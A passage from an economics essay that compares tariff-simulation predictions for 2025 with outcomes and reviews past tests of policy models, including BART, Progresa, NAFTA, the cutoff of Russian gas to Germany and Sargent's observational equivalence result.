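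A modeller who studied the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 would have had no warning of any of this. The gap never exceeded 1.7 points then, because the government made few important exemptions and did not reverse itself.

The size of the gap depends on the definition of the statutory rate. Gopinath and Neiman use the highest rate that anyone paid on each product from each country, which leaves out the North American exemption. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) calculates the rate from the legal texts and finds a September peak of only about 16 percent. On this measure, importers were paying about two-thirds of the statutory rate by February 2026.

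Azzimonti and Titcomb (2026), in *U.S. Import Tariffs in 2025*, break the May 2025 gap into steps. They start with the rate importers would have paid if every announced tariff had applied to their 2024 purchases.

| Calculation | Average tariff, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Announced tariffs, purchases as in 2024 | 17.5% |
| With the new mix of products from each country | 16.9% |
| With the new mix of countries as well | 14.1% |
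| With late and missing collection as well | 9.7% |
| Paid | 8.7% |

The first two steps remove 3.4 points, or almost two-fifths of the gap, and both reflect importers buying less from China and more from countries such as Vietnam. In the three-way split, this part belongs with responses, even though it looks like a smaller tariff. The collection step is the largest, but calculating it required a rough assumption. Azzimonti and Titcomb set the tariff to zero on newly covered goods wherever the paid rate differed from the announced one by more than half a point. Because the gap itself determines which goods are treated as delayed, the 4.4 points is probably best read as an upper limit on delays.

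The gap between announced and paid tariffs may explain part of the failed growth prediction. *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망* (정, 2026) reports that, by the Budget Lab's measure, the average tariff rate rose about 20 points after the April announcement, from 2.5 percent to nearly 23 percent. The rate Gopinath and Neiman found importers paying in September was only about 12 points higher than at the start. If the effect on growth is proportional to the tariff increase, the predicted loss falls from between 0.9 and 1.0 points to between 0.5 and 0.6.

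The wrong policy input therefore accounts for about 0.4 points of the error, and probably more, since duties rose gradually and were much lower over the year as a whole than in September. This part of the error is hard to attribute to the simulation, because the Budget Lab estimated the effects of the announced tariffs and the government then adopted different ones. Anyone who used the estimate as a forecast was also assuming that the government would keep to its announcement.

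### Who bore the cost at the border

A tariff simulation needs a figure for pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in the price US importers pay. Gopinath and Neiman calculate it as

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\text{change in price before tariff} + \text{change in tariff}}{\text{change in tariff}} .$$

The tariff on Chinese goods rose by 28 percentage points in the year to September 2025, and Chinese exporters' prices fell by 2.5 percent. US importers therefore bore $25.5/28$, or 91 percent, of the tariff (the pass-through rate), and the exporters bore the rest.

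Most studies of the 2025 tariffs reach similar results. In *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?*, Mary Amiti and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York applied the method they had used for the 2018–19 tariffs. According to SGI Europe, Germany's Kiel Institute tracked more than 25 million shipments. Gopinath and Neiman's published version (2026) gives a slightly lower figure than their draft. The trade economist Caroline Freund disagrees in *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*.

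| Study | Pass-through, 2018–19 | Pass-through, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopinath and Neiman, draft | 80% | 94% |
| Gopinath and Neiman, published | | 92% |
| New York Fed | 100% | 94% to August, 86% by November |
| Azzimonti and Titcomb | | 98% |
| Kiel Institute | | 96% |
| Freund | | 53% |

(The New York Fed's 2025 figures are as given by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank.)

Some of the spread comes from the same confusion between announced and paid tariffs. Suppose the government announces a 10 percent tariff, importers pay 6 percent, and exporters keep their prices unchanged. The price including the tariff rises by 6 percent. A researcher who divides by the announced tariff gets a pass-through of 60 percent, and one who divides by the paid tariff gets 100 percent. Azzimonti and Titcomb think this is partly why their estimate is higher than the New York Fed's.

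Freund objects that these studies weight every combination of product and country equally, so a textile code with $300 of imports a year counts as much as passenger cars with $82 billion. The top 1 percent of products make up over half of US imports by value. When Freund weights the data by value, exporters absorb 47 percent of the tariff, and the largest supplier of a product absorbs as much as 70 percent. Large suppliers have a market position to protect and profit margins they can cut.

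Weighting by value is the right choice for a whole-economy simulator, which has to get total spending right. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Gopinath and Neiman also report weighted estimates, and their estimate for 2025 drops only from 94 to 88 percent.

Differences in how prices are measured may be another cause, as the toy trade shows. Freund finds that Chinese exporters of toys and dolls cut their prices by 22 percent and absorbed about 80 percent of the tariff. In the official import price index that Gopinath and Neiman use, pass-through for dolls, toys and games was slightly above 100 percent. China supplied nearly 80 percent of these imports in 2024, so a price cut of that size should have been obvious in the index. Freund's prices are total value divided by quantity, which falls if importers switch to cheaper toys. The official index is better evidence here because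 it follows the same items over time, and it suggests that Freund's estimate overstates how much of the tariff exporters absorbed. However, this is only one product group, and for cars the index also shows exporters absorbing some of the tariff, about 10 to 25 percent depending on the method.

A modeller who took pass-through from the 2018–19 tariffs would have assumed 80 to 100 percent for 2025, and most studies of the 2025 tariffs found about that. The extrapolation worked even though the new tariffs were several times larger and covered nearly every country.

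Past exchange rates would have been a much worse guide. When the dollar falls, foreign goods should become more expensive for Americans, much as they do under a tariff. In Gopinath and Neiman's model, an exporter passes on a share

$$\frac{1}{1+\Gamma+\Phi}$$

of a tariff, where $\Gamma$ measures how readily the exporter cuts its profit margin when its price rises and $\Phi$ how much its unit costs fall when it sells less. For exchange rates the numerator is the share of the exporter's costs that are in its own currency. That share is below 1 because many exporters buy inputs priced in dollars. Exporters may also expect a currency movement to reverse, and so leave their dollar prices alone. In the 2025 data, pass-through was 95 percent for tariffs and 8 percent for exchange rates. A modeller who used past currency movements as a stand-in for a tariff would have concluded that foreigners would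 pay nearly all of it.

Import quantities responded less to the 2025 tariffs than to those of 2018–19. In 2018–19, each 1 percent that a tariff added to the cost of a product cut the quantity imported by 2.5 percent over two years. In the year to September 2025, the cut was about 1 percent. Importers may have needed more time, since most of the new tariffs were only a few months old. A simulation that used the older figure would have predicted too large a fall in the first year.

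Shop prices respond later still. Amiti and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent tariff on all imports raises consumer goods prices by about 2.6 percent. Imported goods themselves contribute 1.7 points of this quickly. The other 0.9 points take nine to twelve months and come from US producers, who pay more for imported parts and face less competition. Overall consumer prices rose by 2.6 percent in 2025, the same as in 2024, according to the BEA. Frankel (2025), in *Why didn't Trump's tariffs crash the economy in 2025?*, points out that retailers first sold goods they had stocked before the tariffs and then temporarily accepted lower margins.

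None of these studies can measure the tariffs' effect on the economy as a whole. They compare goods with high tariffs to goods with low ones, so they cannot detect anything that affects all goods equally. The *BPEA discussion* of a related paper, Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), *Tariffs in 2025*, lists exchange rates, interest rates and changes in expectations among these factors. Estimating the effect on total output requires a model of the whole economy.

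### The missing collapse in imports

By October 2026, US imports were almost 5 percent higher than before the first tariff announcement. In *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* (August 2026), Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues at the Federal Reserve built a model to explain why. It is related to the DSGE models that central banks use, with three additions. Horwich (2026) describes these additions more fully in *Why has the U.S. economy been resilient to the largest increase*.

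The first addition is stockpiling. The government announced many tariffs in advance, so importers bought goods before the tariffs took effect. Imports therefore jumped in early 2025, as tariffs were starting to rise, and then fell.

The second is that tariffs rose by different amounts on different goods. The average increase in 2025 was 13 points on consumer goods, 9 points on parts and materials, and 6 points on capital goods (the machinery and equipment that firms invest in). The three kinds of tariff have different effects in the model. A tariff on consumer goods or parts raises prices and lowers output. A tariff on capital goods makes investment less worthwhile, so firms spend less, and output, employment and prices all fall. Tariffs on capital goods are also especially damaging because imports make up 30 percent of US capital goods but only 6 percent of consumer goods. By raising tariffs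 less on capital goods, the government avoided much of the harm to output, but inflation was higher as a result.

The third addition is the boom in artificial intelligence. Imports of AI-related goods, such as servers for data centres, rose by more than 70 percent between 2023 and 2025. Ferrante and colleagues represent the boom as a rise in what firms get for each dollar they invest. When they switch the boom off in the model and leave the tariffs in place, imports fall by 10 percent and GDP by 0.7 percent.

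Each addition belongs to a different part of the error. Stocking up is a response to the tariffs, the unevenness of the tariffs is a matter of policy, and the AI boom is an unrelated event. They also interact. AI equipment faced little or no tariff, so tariffs did little to limit the imports that the boom brought in. A 20 percent tariff on servers would presumably have made the boom smaller, and nobody can say how much of the effect came from the boom itself and how much from the exemption.

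If the 0.7 percent is a departure from the economy's normal path, as is usual in models of this kind, it is close to the Budget Lab's prediction once that prediction is scaled down to the tariffs importers paid. If so, the spring simulations got the effect of tariffs about right, and the AI boom hid that effect. That would be a considerable success for the models, but the evidence for it is a match between two models' results, because nobody observed the US economy of 2025 without an AI boom.

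Ferrante and colleagues also fitted their explanation after the event. They report that the model matches the paths of imports, output and inflation without being tuned to them, which is better than matching only the data it was tuned to. But they already knew those paths when they chose the three additions, and they would have built a different model if imports had collapsed.

A modeller in April 2025 could certainly have included stocking up. Carreras and Lee (2026) find that US firms had started to build up inventories about a year before the tariffs of 2018–19 took effect, so the behaviour was already in the data. The rates on different kinds of goods were partly knowable from the announcements, though the exemptions kept changing. The AI boom had begun, but a model of tariffs could not have predicted its size in 2025.

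Other researchers give the boom less credit for growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) uses the national accounts to show that much of the AI equipment was imported. Spending on an imported server raises investment and imports equally, so it adds nothing directly to GDP. This evidence fits the large effect on imports in Ferrante and colleagues' model better than the idea that AI saved the economy.

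Other events also affected the US economy in 2025. Share prices rose, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times towards the end of the year, and trading partners other than China barely retaliated. These tended to help growth. Two others tended to slow it: the government shut down from 1 October to 12 November, and net immigration fell from a typical 1.2 million a year to below zero, according to Brookings' *Four reasons Trump's economic agenda hasn't tanked the economy*. With so many causes and only one episode, several quite different explanations will fit the growth figure.

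### Which predictions held up

Gopinath and Neiman take three predictions from standard trade theory: importers will pay more for the taxed goods, they will buy from other suppliers, and the dollar will rise. The first prediction held whichever estimate of pass-through is used, and the second held too. China's share of US goods imports fell from about 12 percent at the end of 2024 to 8 percent in September 2025. Imports of laptops from Vietnam and Taiwan, which were not subject to the new tariffs, rose relative to imports of laptops from countries where the tariffs applied.

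The third prediction failed. The dollar rose after the tariffs of 2018–19 but fell substantially in 2025. Gopinath and Neiman suspect that forces other than the tariffs caused the fall, and they may be right. Even so, a modeller who relied on the exchange rate to soften the rise in import prices got the direction of the dollar's movement wrong.

After the 2018 tariffs, higher costs for imported parts destroyed more manufacturing jobs than protection saved. A model fitted to that episode would have predicted clear job losses in 2025, but Azzimonti and Titcomb find hardly any effect on employment. Counties with more protected industries had slightly lower unemployment, and counties more exposed to higher input costs had slightly fewer people in the labour force.

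Predictions based on the 2018–19 tariffs were generally more accurate for particular goods and suppliers than for the dollar, jobs and total output, which also depend on the rest of the economy.

The long-run predictions may never get a proper test. The Budget Lab's estimate that the economy would end up 0.3 to 0.6 percent smaller assumed that the tariffs would stay. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs the president had imposed under emergency powers, and the government replaced them with a temporary 10 percent surcharge. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*, cites a count of more than 50 changes to US tariffs since the president's second term began. Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026) reports that nearly half of tariff revenue in the 2026 fiscal year went back to importers as refunds, so even the rate paid at the border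 overstates what many firms paid in the end.

Frankel expected more of the damage to appear in 2026. Growth instead picked up to an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Inflation did rise. 정 reports that consumer prices in October 2026 were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier, or 3.3 percent higher without food and energy. Some of the increase could be the slow part of the tariff's effect that Amiti and colleagues describe. But the court had cut the tariffs by then, and the investment boom continued, so these figures neither confirm nor refute the original predictions.

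On 25 November 2026 the government announced another round of tariffs, on goods from 14 trading partners, which will take effect in January according to Newman (2026), *Trump Is Raising Prices, Again*. The Budget Lab expects the average rate to rise from 11.2 to 13.9 percent. Importers already pay less than the measured rate, about 7 percent according to Krugman (2026), *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*. Modellers who publish predictions for this round could state the tariff they expect importers to pay, the pass-through they assume and the investment they expect regardless of the tariffs. If a prediction fails, readers could see which of the three was wrong.

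## When theory and causal structure have helped with a new policy

A common response to these failures, proposed by Lucas, is to build the simulator on a theory of why people act as they do. DSGE-Gym can't show whether such simulators predict the effects of a new policy better than models fitted only to past patterns, because its theory was true by construction. Better evidence comes from cases where economists modelled the effect of something new in a real economy and someone later compared the prediction with the outcome.

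### A railway and a school subsidy

In the early 1970s the San Francisco Bay Area was about to open a rail system called BART. It had no past passengers to extrapolate from. The economist Daniel McFadden instead studied how commuters chose between the existing options, such as cars and buses, and estimated how much they disliked each extra minute of travel and each extra dollar of cost. In his model, a commuter picks option $i$ with probability

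$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}},$$

where $V_i$ is a score that falls as the option gets slower or more expensive. A new train is then simply one more option with a travel time and a fare.

If driving scores 2 and the bus scores 0, the formula gives driving 88 percent of trips and the bus 12 percent. If the train's time and fare give it a score of −0.5, the shares become 82 percent for driving, 11 for the bus and 7 for the train.

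McFadden predicted that BART would carry 6.3 percent of commuters. The official forecast was 15 percent, and the actual share was 6.2 percent. In his 2000 Nobel lecture, McFadden said his team had been lucky to get so close, given their margin of error. They had overestimated how many people would walk to the stations and underestimated how many would drive there. He blamed these errors partly on a restriction in the formula. In the example, the same restriction makes cars and buses each lose about 7 percent of their users to the train, although a train probably competes more with buses.

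Another successful prediction concerned Progresa, a programme that paid poor rural families in Mexico to keep their children in school. The government introduced it first in randomly chosen villages, so comparing them with the other villages gives a good measure of its effect. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions without using data from families receiving the subsidy, then used the model to predict the subsidy's effect.

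They could do this because children's wages differed across families. Sending a child to school means giving up what the child could earn, and a subsidy reduces that loss. Suppose a family has 300 pesos of other income and a child who could earn 100. With a school subsidy of 40, it has 340 pesos if the child goes to school and 400 if the child works. An unsubsidised family with 340 pesos of other income and a child who could earn 60 has the same choice. If the two families are otherwise alike, what the second does without a subsidy shows what the first will do with one.

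Todd and Wolpin's predictions tracked the results of the experiment. They also used the model to find a subsidy schedule that should raise schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment did not test that schedule, so the evidence for it is weaker.

BART and Progresa were both new, but they affected people through travel time, money and children's wages, which were already familiar. Researchers could therefore predict their effects using Marschak's method for an untried tax. The method worked for models of one decision at a time, but models of whole economies have a more mixed record.

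### What the NAFTA models missed

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994 and removed nearly all tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Economists had used CGE models to advise governments on it. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) checked three of the most prominent models and found that they had drastically underestimated the growth in trade and missed much of its pattern across industries.

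Kehoe's *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms* gives detailed figures for one of the models, named after the economist Horacio Sobarzo. The table shows the percentage change from 1989 to 2009 in Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada, relative to Mexican GDP, for six of the 21 industries. The last column comes from a simple rule that Kehoe later compared with the model.

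| Industry | Actual | Sobarzo model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal products | 94.8 | 9.5 | 90.9 |
| Non-electrical machinery | 115.8 | 20.7 | 76.9 |
| Chemicals | 218.5 | −2.7 | 115.9 |
| Food | 128.8 | −5.0 | 94.7 |
| Leather | 60.0 | −0.4 | 245.5 |
| Petroleum | −71.2 | −6.8 | 68.1 |
| Correlation with outcome, all 21 industries | | −0.12 | 0.47 |

The model predicted that imports would fall in nine industries, but they fell only in petroleum. The largest increase it predicted was 20.7 percent, but imports grew by more than that in 19 of the 21 industries.

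Kehoe traces the failure to an assumption named after the economist Paul Armington. The models treat American and Mexican scissors as different goods, and modelers estimate Mexican demand for American scissors from how many Mexicans already buy. A tariff cut in the models therefore scales up existing trade. If it raises imports by half, a product with \$100 million of imports gains \$50 million, one with \$1 million gains \$500,000, and one with none stays at zero.

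Trade actually grew most in products that the countries had hardly traded before. Of the 1,855 products that Canada exported to Mexico, the 1,326 least traded made up only 10 percent of the total. Kehoe's rule, which is not based on any theory, uses only the share of each industry's trade that consists of these least traded products, and predicts faster growth where that share is higher.

Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, repeated the comparison for four later trade agreements, including the one between the United States and Chile. They used GTAP, a CGE model popular with governments and international organisations. Its predictions had an average correlation of zero with the outcomes, compared with 0.49 for the simple rule.

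Here a pattern in past data did better than a detailed theory. But the rule doesn't use the tariff, so it can't help a government choose between two agreements.

Nor do these results condemn every CGE model. Kehoe and colleagues note that one performed well in predicting the effects of a Spanish tax reform in 1986. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, found that newer models could have done much better on NAFTA itself. They fitted GTAP and a model in which producers differ in productivity to data from around 1990, then removed the trade barriers. Across 32 trade flows, GTAP's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual changes and the other model's had 0.95. (They left out trade between Canada and Mexico, which is very small and which all the models predicted badly.)

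These results are not directly comparable with Kehoe's, because Fox and colleagues looked at each partner's share of a country's imports, which removes any growth common to all trading partners. The correlation of 0.90 comes from a version of GTAP with a response parameter of 8, which means buyers switch readily between countries when prices change. With a value of 3, the model greatly underestimated the growth in trade. Fox and colleagues chose 8 to match a 2002 study and used figures from 1999 to 2001 for barriers other than tariffs, so an adviser in 1993 would have had neither the study nor the figures.

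### How to separate a policy from other events

Other events can make a correct model look wrong, as with the tariffs of 2025. Between 2002 and 2015, petroleum rose from 1.9 to 33.6 percent of US exports to Chile, mostly because of fracking. Kehoe and colleagues left that industry out, but they could not remove the effects of every other event. Tariffs averaged only about 5 percent before the four agreements they studied, so other changes could easily have hidden the effects of removing them.

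Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, developed a test for this problem. They split each observed change $\Delta y_n$ into the true effect of the policy, $\Delta x_n^*$, and the effect of everything else, $\Delta\eta_n^*$. If the model's prediction $\Delta x_n$ is right, subtracting it from the observed change leaves only the effect of everything else. The remainder should then be unrelated to the tariffs, as long as governments did not set tariffs in response to those other events.

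In the invented example below, a model predicts that buyers will pay the whole of a new tariff. All figures are percentages.

| Product | New tariff | Predicted price change | Actual price change | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 20 | −10 | −30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −30 | −30 |

The predictions have a correlation of only 0.32 with the outcomes, but the remainders in the last column average zero among the taxed products and also among the untaxed ones, so there is no sign that the model is wrong about the tariff. If buyers had paid only half the tariff, A's price would have risen by 40 and B's would have fallen by 20. The taxed products' remainders would then average −10, showing that the model was wrong about the tariff.

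In general, the test calculates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} z_n\,(\Delta y_n - \Delta x_n),$$

where $N$ is the number of outcomes and $z_n$ measures how strongly the tariff changes should affect outcome $n$, with an average of zero. A value far from zero counts against the model. Adão and colleagues tried the test on 1,500 simulated economies in which the model was correct. It wrongly rejected the model about 5 percent of the time, as intended, however large the other shocks were. The ordinary correlation fell steadily as those shocks grew.

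They then tested a well-known model of the 2018–19 US-China trade war, by Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues, which had estimated the cost to the United States at \$7.2 billion, or 0.04 percent of GDP. Across 24,193 changes in prices and tariff revenues, the model's predictions had a correlation of just 0.04 with the actual changes. If the model is right, other events caused over 600 times as much variance as the tariffs did. The new test still did not reject the model.

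This supports the model less than it seems to, because the test could not have distinguished the predicted loss of 0.04 percent of GDP from no loss. Under an extra assumption about the form of the model's mistakes, $\hat\beta$ also estimates the model's average error in percent of GDP. The estimate was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.23. Adão and colleagues call the error small, and it is small compared with the whole economy, but it is nearly four times the predicted loss. The test did have some power, since it rejected versions of the model with very different assumptions about foreign demand. It also rejected some of the original model's predictions when Adão and colleagues tested export prices, import prices and tariff revenues separately.

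Fajgelbaum and colleagues had estimated the model's parameters from the same trade war, so its success was not a forecast either. The test also can't detect an error that is the same size for every outcome.

The test would be harder to apply to the 2025 tariffs because they largely spared the goods in the AI boom. A researcher would have to account for that boom before comparing goods with high and low tariffs.

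### Germany without Russian gas

In early 2022 Germany bought more than half of its natural gas from Russia. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, economists including Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick published an estimate that if the supply stopped, output would be 1 to 3 percent lower in the first year than it would otherwise have been. Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups estimated the loss at 6 to 12 percent, and the German chancellor called such use of mathematical models irresponsible.

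Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, look back at the prediction. They explain its logic with a simple formula for output, in which gas accounts for a share $\alpha$ of costs and $\sigma$ measures how easily the economy can replace it with other things. If $G$ is the amount of gas relative to its normal level and everything else stays the same, output relative to normal is

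$$Y = \left[\alpha\, G^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} .$$

Gas made up about 1 percent of Germany's total spending. The table shows what the formula gives when the gas supply falls by 20 percent. The second row adds a case that Moll and colleagues do not discuss.

| Ease of replacing gas ($\sigma$) | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 0 (impossible) | 20% |
| 0.02 | 12% |
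| 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% |

Even a little flexibility greatly reduces the predicted loss, because gas is such a small part of the economy. But the table also shows that the forecast depended heavily on $\sigma$, which nobody could measure precisely. A $\sigma$ of 0.02 gives the most pessimistic forecast in the debate, and 0.05 gives a loss within the range that Moll's group predicted. The group relied on existing estimates of $\sigma$, and within two weeks added historical examples of firms and households coping with sudden shortages.

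Russia cut its deliveries sharply in June and ended them through the main pipeline at the end of August. Germany replaced much of the missing gas with imports from other countries. From July 2022 to March 2023, it used 20 percent less gas than usual, and its industry used 26 percent less. Industrial production should have fallen by about as much if gas had been impossible to replace, but it declined only slightly. Output in energy-intensive industries did fall by nearly 20 percent, but their customers could often import those products instead. The chemical company BASF replaced some of its German ammonia with ammonia from its plants abroad.

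German GDP grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter, and then stagnated. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't show how the economy would have done with Russian gas. But the figures rule out the worst forecasts, because a loss of 12 percent would imply that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent. They are much less useful for deciding whether the loss was 1 percent, 3 percent or somewhat more. James Hamilton, commenting on Moll and colleagues, agrees that the prediction was largely correct but notes that German output had fallen on average since the invasion.

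One intermediate step gives a better test of the mechanism. The economists had also used an approximation that needs only the share of national spending that goes on gas:

$$\Delta \log(\text{spending}) \approx s\,\Delta\log m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta s\,\Delta\log m ,$$

where "spending" is the country's total spending adjusted for inflation, $m$ is gas imports and $s$ is the share. If gas is hard to replace, its price soars and the share rises a lot. They assumed that the share would rise from 1.2 to 4.8 percent if imports fell by 30 percent, which gives a loss of about 1 percent. The actual share rose from about 1 to 4 percent. A catastrophic loss would have required a far larger increase.

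The actual cutoff was also easier to cope with than the immediate spring stop in the original question. Moll and colleagues argue that Germany would have coped with an immediate stop too. Its gas stores were 65 percent full at the end of the winter, and the Russian gas that arrived after 1 April amounted to about 40 percent of storage capacity, so the stores would still have been 25 percent full without it. Mild weather explains less than 13 percent of the gas savings in 2022.

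Some parts of the analysis did less well. The original model left out how higher energy bills reduce other spending and therefore employment, and its builders allowed for this only by rounding their highest estimate up from 2.3 to 3 percent. In August they predicted that power stations would use 45 percent less gas, but the saving was only 2 percent, partly because French nuclear plants produced less electricity than usual.

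Government policy helped the prediction come true. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that such models assume prices still give people an incentive to save. Germany kept that incentive by giving households a credit based on their past gas use, so anyone who used less still saved the full market price of the gas they didn't use. If the government had capped the price instead, people would have had less reason to cut back, and the model might have been wrong.

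### Few cases, and not a random sample

Few predictions can be judged as clearly as those for BART and Progresa. These cases also aren't a random sample, so they can show how a theory succeeds or fails but not how often. BART and Progresa are famous partly because the predictions were good, and a bad forecast for a local railway seldom becomes a textbook example. Moll and colleagues were judging their own prediction, in a debate where they had been publicly attacked. NAFTA attracted attention because it was large and many economists had made predictions about it.

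### Comparisons across many groups

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by fitting many models in one setting and testing them all in others. Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei, Annie Liang and Chaofeng Wu did this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), using experiments that asked people what guaranteed payment they would consider as good as a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of \$100. Machine-learning models were more accurate than economic models when the researchers fitted and tested both on the same group of people, but less accurate when they tested both on other groups and gambles.

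The economic models lost little accuracy in the conditions they were fitted to. Liang describes a measure called completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that a model achieves. If the naive guess has an error of 100, the best possible prediction has an error of 60 and the model has an error of 64, the model is 90 percent complete. Several studies of gambles have found that economic models are nearly complete.

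A simple model shows how theory can help with unfamiliar gambles. Suppose people value a gamble that pays $z$ with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing, at

$$p^{1/a}\,z ,$$

where $a$ measures their attitude to risk. If $a$ is 0.8, a 50 percent chance of \$100 is worth \$42 to them, and a 50 percent chance of \$1,000 is worth \$420. A random forest averages many decision trees, so it too goes flat outside its data. If it has seen only prizes up to \$100, it may value the \$1,000 gamble at about \$42 as well. Real people might be more cautious with larger sums, so \$420 could be too high, but it is probably much closer.

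*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, seems to be evidence against the idea that causal models transfer better to new conditions. It covers 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, Nastl and Hardt fitted some models to only the variables that plausibly cause the outcome and others to all the variables, then tested both kinds on the original population and a different one. The models that used all the variables were more accurate on both populations in every task. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy on the new population. Machine-learning methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better.

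These two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The economic models of gambles contain a formula for how the answer changes with the prize or the probability. Nastl and Hardt's causal models contain only a list of variables, and a flexible algorithm still has to learn the relationship from the data. For a gamble, a list that included the prize would not be enough to work out what a prize ten times larger is worth.

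Leaving out variables also throws away information. Suppose a researcher fits a model to data from one city and uses it to predict people's wages in another. A causal model includes education because it affects wages, but leaves out rents because high rents are largely a result of high wages. However, rents also indicate whether a city has many well-paid jobs, which the data may not record in any other way. A model that includes rents will probably predict wages better in both cities.

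Now suppose the city introduces rent control. Rents fall, so the model with all the variables predicts lower wages, although the policy doesn't directly affect wages. The causal model's prediction doesn't change. Nastl and Hardt compared existing populations, where relationships like the one between rents and wages often still hold. They did not test what happens when a government deliberately changes one of the variables.

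### What has to stay the same

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed transportability theory to determine when a causal result from one setting can be used in another. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every mechanism that may differ between the two settings. The theory then shows whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the new setting and, if so, how.

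In a simple case, the settings differ only in their mix of people. The effect in the new setting is then an average of the effects on each group, weighted by the new mix:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $do(x)$ means that someone sets the policy to $x$, $z$ is the type of person, and the star marks the new setting. Suppose that in an experiment, a school subsidy raises attendance by 10 percentage points among very poor families and 2 points among others. The average effect would be 6 points in a region where half the families are very poor and 8.4 points in a region where 80 percent are.

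That calculation assumes that very poor families respond in the same way in both regions. If families in the second region have no secondary school nearby, they may hardly respond at all. The researcher would have to mark that difference in the diagram, and the formula would then no longer apply without new data from the second region. So the researcher has to know which mechanisms differ between the regions, and can't learn this from the first region's data. Leaving out a mark assumes that the mechanism is the same in both.

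The earlier cases depended on the same knowledge. McFadden assumed, roughly correctly, that commuters would value time and money on a train much as they did on a bus. The NAFTA models were built on the mistaken assumption that the products countries already traded could be used to predict which ones they would trade without tariffs. Mexico could check Todd and Wolpin's assumptions by trying the subsidy in some villages first, but a government can't test a national tariff this way.

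## When several simulators fit the past equally well but disagree about a new policy

Historical data often can't single out the right simulator for a policy that a government can't try out first, such as a national tariff. Two simulators can match every past observation equally well and still give different answers about the new policy, because the difference between them affects their predictions only under conditions that have not yet occurred. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

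### Two models with the same past

Thomas Sargent proved a general result of this kind in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975; journal version 1976). A simplified version uses two models of how money supply growth, $m$, affects output, $y$ (measured from its normal level).

In model A, only surprises matter. The central bank has always set money growth at half its previous value plus a random surprise $e$. People know this, so they expect half of last year's growth:

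$$y_t = m_t - \text{expected } m_t, \qquad m_t = 0.5\,m_{t-1} + e_t .$$

In model B, expectations play no part:

$$y_t = m_t - 0.5\,m_{t-1} .$$

The table starts after a year in which money grew by 4.

| Year | Money growth | Growth people expected | Output, model A | Output, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New policy, first year | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
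| New policy, every later year | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The models would make the same predictions for any number of years under the old policy, so no holdout test from that period could tell them apart. Then the central bank announces that money will grow by 4 every year, and people believe it. Model A predicts no effect on output, while model B predicts output 3 above normal in the first year and 2 above normal in every later year of the policy.

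The two models also lead to opposite advice. In model B the bank could hold output at any level $y^*$ by setting $m_t = y^* + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$. In model A that rule would not control output, because people would learn it and stop being surprised.

Sargent explains in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* that two models can fit the past equally well but disagree about a new policy in almost any economy that runs steadily under a single policy rule. Data from that economy cannot show which model would still hold if the rule changed.

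A modeller can choose between the simulators by making an assumption, but the assumption then determines the answer. In 1967 Robert Solow and James Tobin each proposed a test of whether expected inflation affects unemployment. They could not use the data to separate the effect of expected inflation from the weights people give to past inflation when forming their expectations, so they assumed that the weights add up to 1. Sargent shows that this can give the wrong answer. If only 30 percent of inflation carries over from one period to the next and people know it, the correct weight is 0.3. The test then finds that expected inflation has 70 percent of the effect of surprise inflation, even if it actually has none.

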